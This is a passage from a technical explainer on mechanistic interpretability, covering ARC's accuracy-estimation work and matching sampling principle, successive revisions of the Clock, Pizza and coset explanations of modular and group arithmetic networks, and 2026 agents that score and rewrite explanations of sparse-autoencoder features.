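a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest one appeared. Each neuron has its own a and b. The formula accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variance in these signals, though only about 95 per cent on some subsets. It also fits ARC's account, because a leave-one-out maximum equals M unless the number left out is the largest, in which case it equals S. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, had not looked at ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the model keeps track of the position of the second-largest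 number.

The other reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole hidden state and found that it moves along a spiral as the model processes a sequence. The output weights convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large separates sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. Almost every ablation he tried badly damaged accuracy, so the neurons that ARC hadn't explained clearly contribute to it.

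Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps are all linear, so a single matrix can replace them. He needed a different matrix for every pair of positions the two largest numbers could occupy, and he wasn't sure he had "exactly followed the brief".

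He had not estimated the accuracy, and one of his findings suggests why that would be hard to do from his analysis. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, the model became 100 per cent accurate. Its mistakes on ordinary sequences must therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which his matrices leave out. An account of how the model handles two numbers can be correct and still give no reason to expect 95.3 per cent accuracy rather than 100.

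No one appears to have completed the explanation since. At the end of August, Hilton still called the AlgZoo models "uninterpreted" in the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026).

### Competing with random sampling

Full understanding is so demanding that ARC mostly uses an easier test. It measures how close an estimate gets to the model's true accuracy for a given amount of computation, and compares the result with that from running the model on random inputs.

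For the 432-parameter model, 10,000 random sequences would give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes 2,880 multiplications, so the estimate takes about 29 million. A mechanistic method passes if its average squared error is no larger than sampling's for the same amount of computation. Like Wu, ARC suggests taking this average over many copies of the model with noise added to their weights. ARC would regard a pass as a major research breakthrough, even though sampling involves no understanding of the model.

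ARC conjectures that it is always possible to do this well, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. For every network design M there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there should be an explanation π about as long as the weights or shorter. Given π, the estimator should need no more time than running the network on about 1/ε² samples, up to a constant factor, and it should satisfy

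average of (G − true average output)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling. An early version required only the network's overall average, so π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, so a single number in π is not enough.

The argument for the principle again assumes that a result too surprising to be luck has a reason. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Perhaps several gates share an input, in which case π can record this and G can correct for it. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π can record that only those bits matter, and G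 can run the circuit on every combination. If G has time to run only 512 of them, it will do slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC's general claim is only that G can match sampling.

ARC expects much larger gains when a network has a lot of structure. For example, suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take around 10¹⁸ samples to see the disaster happen once, but someone who knows about the three events can estimate each probability separately from about three million samples in total.

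The principle has two weaknesses as a guide to real networks. First, ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although avoiding random sampling is a reasonable rule of thumb. Second, an explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC addresses this with a stronger version of the principle, in which a second algorithm watches training and builds the explanation in roughly the same amount of time. Nobody has shown that this is possible for networks like those in AlgZoo.

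### Networks with random weights

In May 2026 ARC published the method for wide random networks mentioned earlier. The simplest case is a single neuron. Suppose it computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent standard normal numbers. We can calculate its average output without running it. The sum 3x + 4y is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron outputs the positive part of this sum, which averages 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

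In later layers the totals are no longer exactly normal, so the method tracks their cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution and are zero for a normal distribution. The method updates the cumulants at every layer and drops those above some order K. This works because the higher-order cumulants are small when a network is wide and its weights are random.

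*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, its method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, but the method also performed well in experiments with ReLUs. ARC reports that, with about as much computation as N samples, the method sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30 per cent when that probability was 100 times smaller than 1/N. Sampling would usually have found no such event. However, the method often takes longer than sampling on an actual computer, because ARC has not adapted it to the hardware.

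The same month, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extended the approach to three mathematical problems. These are finding the probability that a random point lies on the right side of each of a set of random planes through the origin, counting the solutions of random logic puzzles, and calculating permanents, which are sums of products of a table's entries. The method multiplies in one condition at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping what is likely to matter for the final average. It roughly matches or beats sampling on the planes and the puzzles, but not on permanents.

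These results tell us little about explanations, because random weights contain no trained structure to point out and π can be empty.

### The estimation challenge

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the same problem to the public in 2026. Contestants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

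One entry (skye_nygaard, 2026, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*) ran every network on the same set of inputs, chosen to balance one another out. Its squared error on the public test networks was about 2.7 times lower than the reference figure for random sampling. This improvement didn't depend on knowing anything about a particular network's weights, so a method can beat random sampling without finding an explanation. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center reserves some of the prize money for the method that adds most to its understanding of the problem, and prefers mechanistic methods to those that rely heavily on sampling.

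Depth probably explains much of the result. ARC conjectures that the squared error of its method is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the number of neurons in each. In its published test with four layers of 256 neurons, L/n was 1/64. In the first phase of the challenge it was 1/8, which makes the limit 512 times higher when K is 3. The second phase uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, so the ratio is back to 1/64. AIcrowd says the organisers made this change to help methods like ARC's. A good result for those methods would mostly be evidence about networks that are much wider than they are deep. Entries close on 17 October 2026.

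### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights, and the inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that drops all high-order cumulants would miss what the network has learned. ARC hopes that an explanation could list the ones to keep. So far, ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained.

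Unlike the networks in the May results, the 432-parameter model is also narrow and recurrent. It has only 16 hidden neurons, whereas the method depends on the network being wide. Because it is recurrent, it uses the same weights at every step, which lets structure build up that would be very unlikely in an ordinary random network. In 2025, ARC described random recurrent networks as an unsolved problem and thought that solving it might be major progress towards the whole conjecture. So this model would be a hard case even with random weights.

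ARC regards its neuron-by-neuron work on AlgZoo as a warm-up, and wants an algorithm that could do the same for networks of any size. It describes this approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". If the algorithm succeeded on the 432-parameter model, ARC could calculate the model's 95.3 per cent accuracy from its weights, but people might still not know what most of the other eleven neurons do.

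## How explanations of networks that do modular and group arithmetic were revised

Networks that do modular arithmetic have been studied far more than ARC's 432-parameter model, which only a few people have tried to explain. Since 2023, several teams have extended or contradicted one another's explanations of these networks. In modular addition, the total wraps around as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

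### Adding angles on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Their main model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs.

They claimed that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles. These are 0.5 and −0.87 for the 10, and 0 and 1 for the 3. It combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

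cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The results are 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is the angle of 1 on the clock. The network then scores each candidate answer c, at angle γ, by cos(α + β − γ). The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart and their scores hardly differ. The network avoids this by using five circles, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. Each number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round from the one before it, depending on the circle. On the circle with steps of 14, neighbours are 45 degrees apart, but numbers that differ by 8 almost coincide, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores 0.998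 on that circle, but it scores −0.99 on the circle with steps of 35.

The evidence was unusually good. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of waves at these five frequencies. The cosine and sine of the combined angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations along the corresponding directions. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt the model's performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

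The explanation also changed how grokking was understood. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do during training if it used only the five frequencies. This began to improve long before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. The jump came afterwards, while weight decay, which pushes weights to stay small during training, was removing the memorised answers.

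The identities require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but an MLP only adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons were close to the right kind of product, and that replacing those activations with the products raised the loss by only 3 per cent. They did not show how a layer of ReLUs produces these products.

### A second algorithm in similar networks

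Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some of these, they fixed the attention so that every head gave the same weight to every position, whatever the input. These networks also represented numbers as points on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but they didn't use the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

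The alternative starts from the point midway between the two numbers. On a clock face with a radius of 1, these pairs all add up to 1:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9 and 4 | 195° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 |

All the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, in the direction of either 15 or 195 degrees. Doubling these angles gives 30 and 390 degrees, which both point to the 1 because 390 is a full turn plus 30. So the network can average the two vectors and then double the angle, without multiplying one input by the other. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

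It has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. This shows in the formulas for the logits, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the network failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The team also compared how a logit responded to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The two effects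 should be identical in a network that uses only the average of the vectors. Their similarity was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

These results showed that the account of the original network did not hold for modular addition in general, though they did not refute it for that network. Zhong and colleagues also investigated when it applied. They trained one-layer networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. After several tries, they obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention by making it eight times as wide as usual.

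The map covers only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their threshold for calling an arrangement circular was strict, so some of the rest may be imperfect circles, but a full account of modular addition in transformers would have to explain the others.

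### How the neurons double an angle

The Pizza algorithm replaces the unexplained multiplication with the doubling of an angle, which was also unexplained. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that ReLUs can in principle double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, but they found that trained networks do something more complicated. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out what the networks do.

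Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a phase φ, which sets the angle at which it is most active. If t is half the combined angle of the two inputs, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(t + φ)). Its effect on the logit of an answer at angle γ is proportional to cos(γ + 2φ), so its output phase is double its input phase. Neurons with φ near −t are the most active, and they most increase the logits of answers with γ near 2t, the full combined angle of the inputs.

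Adding up the neurons amounts to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at φ and whose width comes from the weights. With enough neurons spread evenly round the circle, the total would be exactly

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − γ)

with φ running over a full turn. In the main network the rectangles miss the true area by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved limits on this error that hold for every input, with a calculation that doesn't run the inputs. These limits were 48 to 70 per cent. They are at least ten times looser than the truth, mainly because the proof can't take account of errors that partly cancel, but a proof with no information about the neurons could not have got much below 85 per cent.

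Something else didn't fit. In the complete network, which was supposed to be using the Pizza algorithm, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker response that most neurons have at double their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when the two numbers are opposite each other, exactly where the Pizza algorithm fails. Suppose this term has half the weight of the main one. For two equal numbers, the right answer then scores 0.5 instead of 1, and for two opposite numbers it scores 0.5 instead of 0. The total depends much less on the difference between a and b, so it looks more like the Clock.

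Zhong and colleagues had already noticed extra circles that produce this term. They concluded that the circles mattered little in the fully trained network, because accuracy was still 99.7 per cent without them. But accuracy measures only whether the correct answer has the highest logit, so it could not show how much the extra circles changed the logits.

The rectangle explanation doesn't account for every network either. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with fixed attention. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, apart from neurons that were mostly constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. The other 24 fit less well. The study didn't include networks with ordinary attention, such as the one that started this line of research.

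### From clock faces to shuffled cards

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group is a set of actions in which doing one action after another always has the same effect as some single action in the set, and every action can be undone. Turning a wheel by multiples of 1/113 of a turn is one group. Another, called S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row. The order of actions matters in S5. With just three cards, A B C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, but doing the swaps in the other order gives C A B. A network trained on S5 is given two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order.

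Mathematicians often study a group through its representations, which assign each action a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined action. The simplest useful representation of S5 assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Combining two odd rearrangements gives an even one, just as −1 × −1 is 1. The standard representation, another one for S5, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

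In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) claimed that networks with one hidden layer solve such tasks by multiplying these matrices. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix and the sum reaches its maximum, which is 4 for a 4 × 4 matrix. For turns of a wheel, the sum is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

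The main S5 network had 7 neurons for the even-or-odd representation, 119 for the standard one, and 2 that were never active. The input weights contained only those two representations. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix for the combined action almost perfectly from the activations. When they removed the part of the activations that encoded this matrix for the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups, although separate training runs often learned different representations.

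The explanation was again weakest on multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues showed with an explicit calculation how ReLU neurons could multiply in one dimension, where the matrices are single numbers, but most of the S5 network's computation required multiplying 4 × 4 matrices.

### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the same experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation starts from the 24 rearrangements of five cards that leave the first card where it is. These form a smaller group inside S5. The other 96 rearrangements fall into four sets of 24, according to where they send that card, and all five sets are called cosets.

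On this account, a typical neuron helps to answer one question about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves the card in position 1 to position 5. That happens only if the first rearrangement takes the card to some position j and the second takes whatever is in position j to position 5. The neuron adds one number from each row:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
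| First rearrangement moves 1 to j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second rearrangement moves j to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the card goes from position 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron is silent. If the first rearrangement moves it to position 2 but the second fills position 5 from position 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves the first card to position 5. The neuron is also silent when the total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed for those cases. There are 25 questions like whether the first card ends up in position 5, and together their answers identify the combined rearrangement.

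Both teams could find support in the same networks. For the standard representation, the sum along the diagonal is always one less than the number of cards that the combined rearrangement and c put in the same place. Counting those cards therefore ranks the answers in the same order as multiplying the matrices, so no test of the logits alone could have distinguished the two accounts. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well, and report that they could not find the matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional case. The accounts don't conflict in that case, because whether a rearrangement is even or odd depends on which coset it belongs to.

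What favoured cosets was the behaviour of single neurons. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on the equivalent group for six cards, the great majority of neurons took almost exactly one value on each coset, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Stander and colleagues also changed the trained networks in ways that should matter only if they were right:

- Reversing the signs of both numbers a neuron adds should do no harm, since zero stays zero. Accuracy on S5 remained at 100 per cent.
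- Reversing only one of them should stop the pairs from cancelling. Accuracy fell to zero.
- Replacing every ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then catch negative totals as well. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

The last result is the most persuasive. People don't usually expect to improve a trained network by swapping its nonlinearity for another one.

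### Corners that move onto corners

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked and that explains much of what each had seen. It is easiest to picture with a tetrahedron, where any rearrangement of the four corners is also a rotation or reflection of the whole solid. The same action can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix or as a list of which corner goes where. For five cards, the solid has five corners in four dimensions, and the matrices are those of the standard representation.

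In the networks that Wu and colleagues trained, each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, b and b′. For inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, its weights are close to

weight for x: bᵀρ(x)a

weight for y: −aᵀρ(y)b′

weight for z: −bᵀρ(z)b′

where ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and a is a direction shared by all the neurons in the same circuit. Because the matrices only move corners onto corners, the weight for x can take just five values. These are the coset values in the table above. The two input weights cancel when the combined action moves b′ to b. When it doesn't, the neuron may fire, and if so it lowers the logit of every answer that would move b′ to b. The right answer escapes all these penalties.

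The formulas support part of each earlier account. The weights consist of representation matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said, but no neuron has to multiply one matrix by another. Stander and colleagues were right that the neurons compare cosets. Neither team had described how the corners and the shared direction link a neuron's input weights to its output weights. Wu and colleagues call their account a step towards unifying the other two, and for some representations they can prove that a circuit of this form always ranks the right answer first.

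They then compared the explanations by turning each into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. The proof uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which its logit for the right answer exceeds the others. It then puts an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. The margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so it only has to be calculated once.

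Wu and colleagues used the new explanation to prove that 45 per cent of the S5 networks were at least 95 per cent accurate, and the proofs ran three times faster than checking every input. With only the earlier explanations, they could not get any useful guarantee with less computation than checking every input.

The explanation has not necessarily failed for the other 55 per cent of networks. A guarantee of 94 per cent would also have fallen below the threshold, and a clumsy proof can give a weak guarantee even when the explanation is good, as happened with the largest-number model. The comparison with the earlier accounts is also inconclusive, because it shows only that one team, which had its own explanation to defend, found no good proof from its rivals' explanations. Still, neither earlier paper contains the link between input and output weights, and without that link it's hard to see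 how anyone could limit the neurons' effect on the logits.

### One algorithm behind several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In a simple case of that theorem, a whole number below 15 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3, respectively. Each remainder puts the number in a coset, and the two cosets have only that number in common.

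Since 113 is prime, addition modulo 113 has no smaller groups inside it that could supply exact cosets, so the paper uses approximate ones. The circle with steps of 14 shows how these could work. Numbers that differ by 8 land close together on it, so it narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the other circles narrow that set until one number is left.

This would connect modular addition to the work on cards, where cosets also turned out to matter. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza still matters, because predicting which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong requires knowing which of the two it uses. The abstract account is more useful for guessing what a new kind of network will learn.

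*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the original trigonometric finding beyond transformers to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. It examines them on a version of modular addition where the numbers are images. When each number always has the same image, the model groks, and its activations match the identities for adding angles. This match concerns which quantities the model computes, so later work could still change the explanation of how it computes them.

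### Which revisions the earlier evidence could have prompted

| Revision | What it did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues on the Clock | Narrowed the scope | Similar networks with fixed attention |
| Yip and colleagues on the Pizza | Filled a gap | A doubling step known only from its inputs and outputs |
| Chughtai and colleagues on the Clock | Unified two tasks | The same method applied to other groups |
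| Stander and colleagues on matrix multiplication | Corrected the mechanism | Neurons with only a few distinct values |
| Wu and colleagues on matrices and cosets | Unified two accounts | Two conflicting explanations of the same networks |
| *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* on Clock and Pizza | Unified two accounts | Different algorithms for the same task |

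The sorting is a little rough. For example, when Yip's team found the extra term in the logits, they also corrected the belief that the accompanying circles hardly matter.

Further tests on the original network could not have revealed the Pizza algorithm, because that network doesn't use it. Finding it required training different networks. The gap filled by the explanation using rectangles was easier to see, since anyone could ask how a ReLU multiplies.

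The correction is the most worrying case, because Chughtai and colleagues had done the checks that researchers usually recommend. Their algorithm solves the task, and their ablations came out as predicted. Their account left about 15 per cent of the variance in the logits unexplained, but removing that remainder made no difference to the loss. A small or harmless remainder was therefore not evidence that the mechanism was right.

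A gap in the paper's evidence was a better warning. Matrix multiplication was the only step that Chughtai and colleagues had mostly inferred from the neurons' inputs and outputs, and later work replaced that step. The Pizza algorithm differs from the Clock algorithm at the corresponding step, where the network combines its two inputs.

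## How written explanations of features are scored and rewritten

Several teams spent years revising explanations of networks that do arithmetic. A sparse autoencoder may have 16,000 features for a single layer, too many for people to study each one that closely. Researchers therefore mostly have language models write short explanations of the features, such as "fires on dates". In 2026, several teams built systems that also test and rewrite these explanations.

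### Turning a sentence into predictions

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored an explanation by using it to simulate a neuron. They gave GPT-4 the explanation and a passage, and it had to guess how active the neuron was on each token, from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Here is a made-up example:

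| | We | met | on | 3 | March | in | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess from "fires on dates" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess from "fires on numbers" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.87 for "dates" and 0.06 for "numbers".

Simulation requires a guess for every token. Two later tests, which Paulo and colleagues used in 2025 on very large sets of features, require simpler judgments. In a detection test, a language model reads the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active in each one. In a fuzzing test, the model reads passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those are the tokens the feature responds to. For a feature that responds to dates, the explanation "passages about meetings" might score well on detection if such passages often contain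 dates, but it should score badly on fuzzing.

### How counterexamples decide the edit

Suppose a feature is active on a day followed by a month, and a researcher tests two explanations on six phrases.

| Phrase | Feature active? | "Numbers" predicts | "Dates in March" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 June | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 November | Yes | Yes | No |
| Room 12 | No | Yes | No |
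| £40 | No | Yes | No |
| 1,500 metres | No | Yes | No |

"Numbers" is too broad. It finds all three active phrases, so its recall is 100 per cent, but only half of its "yes" predictions are right, so its precision is 50 per cent. "Dates in March" is too narrow, with a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 33. Detection tests often combine the two figures as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

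which gives 0.67 for "numbers" and 0.5 for "dates in March".

The mistakes are more useful than the scores. "Room 12" and "£40" show that the first explanation is too broad, while "12 June" shows that the second is too narrow. Correcting either one could lead to "a day and a month". The researcher would then need new phrases, such as "12/06" and "Christmas Day", to test whether the feature responds to dates written in other ways. If all her active phrases had come from March, the test would not have shown that "dates in March" was too narrow.

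### FeatureExplainer

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe FeatureExplainer, an agent that makes several explanations compete. (An agent here is a language model that can run experiments and choose the next one.) It usually starts from a one-pass explanation based on the feature's strongest examples. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model under study, and calculates seven scores:

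- detection, as above
- fuzzing, with one or two tokens highlighted in each passage
- how much better the active passages fit the explanation than the inactive ones do, according to a language model
- how much closer the explanation's wording is to the active passages than to the inactive ones, according to a program that compares the meanings of texts
- the p-value of a test of whether activations are higher on the active passages
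- the size of that difference in standard deviations
- a language model's overall rating of the explanation

The agent ranks the explanations on each score and averages the ranks. It then looks at where the explanations did worst and writes a revision that differs from earlier attempts in meaning and structure. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same explanation stays ranked first, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new negative prompts cause no more false alarms. If two explanations with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and labels the feature polysemantic.

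Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested this on SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 models, comparing each feature's original explanation with four revisions. A revision came top for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one original, a revision would come top 80 per cent of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that and the result for GPT-4o mini is lower, so the win rates don't show that a typical revision was better than the original.

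One of their case studies is more persuasive. It concerns a feature originally explained as expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was in informal French. On the prompts written for the original explanation, the feature's average activation was no higher where it should have been active than where it should not. On the prompts written for the best revision, it was 2.5 standard deviations higher.

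The scores for the other revisions are less reassuring. Two of them use almost the same words to describe informal French syntax and colloquial wording in discussions of technology. One had a difference of 1.39 standard deviations in the right direction, and the other had a difference of 0.72 in the wrong direction. Each explanation is tested on its own prompts, so the prompts may account for more of this gap than the explanations do.

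The fuzzing score looks faulty too. The agent highlights random tokens in active passages, and the published definition counts every "yes" in the explanation's favour. But a precise explanation should often get a "no", because random tokens are often the wrong ones. Three of the four French revisions scored zero on fuzzing.

With GPT-4o mini, the procedure takes 13 model calls and about three minutes per feature. It costs $0.006, compared with $0.0002 for a one-pass explanation, so cost is hardly a reason to avoid further testing.

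### DAFI: what triggers a feature and what it causes

The explanation "fires on dates" describes when a feature is active, but not what it does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that explains what triggers a feature, what effect the feature has, and how the two are connected. In the paper's main example, a feature is active on words such as "kitten", and amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

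To test the description of the trigger, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to the description, and closely related prompts that shouldn't. Activation coverage is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of the second group that doesn't. For the date feature, "numbers" would have low coverage because its prompts would include text like "Room 12". "Dates in March" would have full coverage, but it would have lower boundary rejection if the related prompts included "12 June".

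To test the description of the effect, DAFI amplifies the feature and records which tokens' logits rise and fall most:

output score = (rises the description covers − falls it covers) / total rises

Suppose the logits rise by 3 for "cute", 2 for "lovely" and 1 for "Tuesday", and fall by 1.5 for "fierce". The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 points but has 1.5 subtracted because it also covers "fierce", so it scores 0.58. Liu and colleagues added this penalty because a broad description could score high on their first version by covering every token that rose.

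A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5. An explanation passes if coverage and boundary rejection are both at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5 and the connection is rated at least 4. Otherwise DAFI revises the part that failed, for up to ten rounds. It narrows the trigger if coverage is low and adds exclusions if boundary rejection is low.

The share of explanations that passed every test rose from 8 to 80 per cent on 250 Gemma 2 features. The output score, which measures descriptions of effects, improved most, from 0.33 to 0.70. Average coverage rose from 0.87 to 0.94, and boundary rejection from 0.80 to 0.93. DAFI's descriptions of triggers scored 91 per cent on 100 of these features, against 78 per cent for an earlier agent called SAGE.

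These gains are measured with the same scores that DAFI used to revise its explanations and choose the best round, so they probably overstate the improvement. Liu and colleagues had a second language model repeat the judgements, and it agreed on 87 per cent of pass decisions about effects and 80 per cent of those about connections. Two of the paper's authors also rated 40 of the connections without seeing DAFI's scores, and each agreed with more than 92 per cent of its pass decisions. But all these judges saw only evidence DAFI had already collected, so they couldn't discover inputs it had missed. The pass rate for connections would also fall from 80 to 16 per cent if they had to score 5 instead of 4 to pass.

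DAFI found that a feature's trigger and effect often express different concepts, which a description of triggers alone would miss. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both, the trigger and effect expressed the same concept in only 29 per cent of cases. In 64 per cent, the concepts were different but related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. In the other 7 per cent, no connection was apparent, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

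### HyVE: testing parts of a circuit

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE to explain attention heads and MLP layers in circuits that have already been located. HyVE observes a component's activations, proposes what it does, and designs an intervention to test the proposal.

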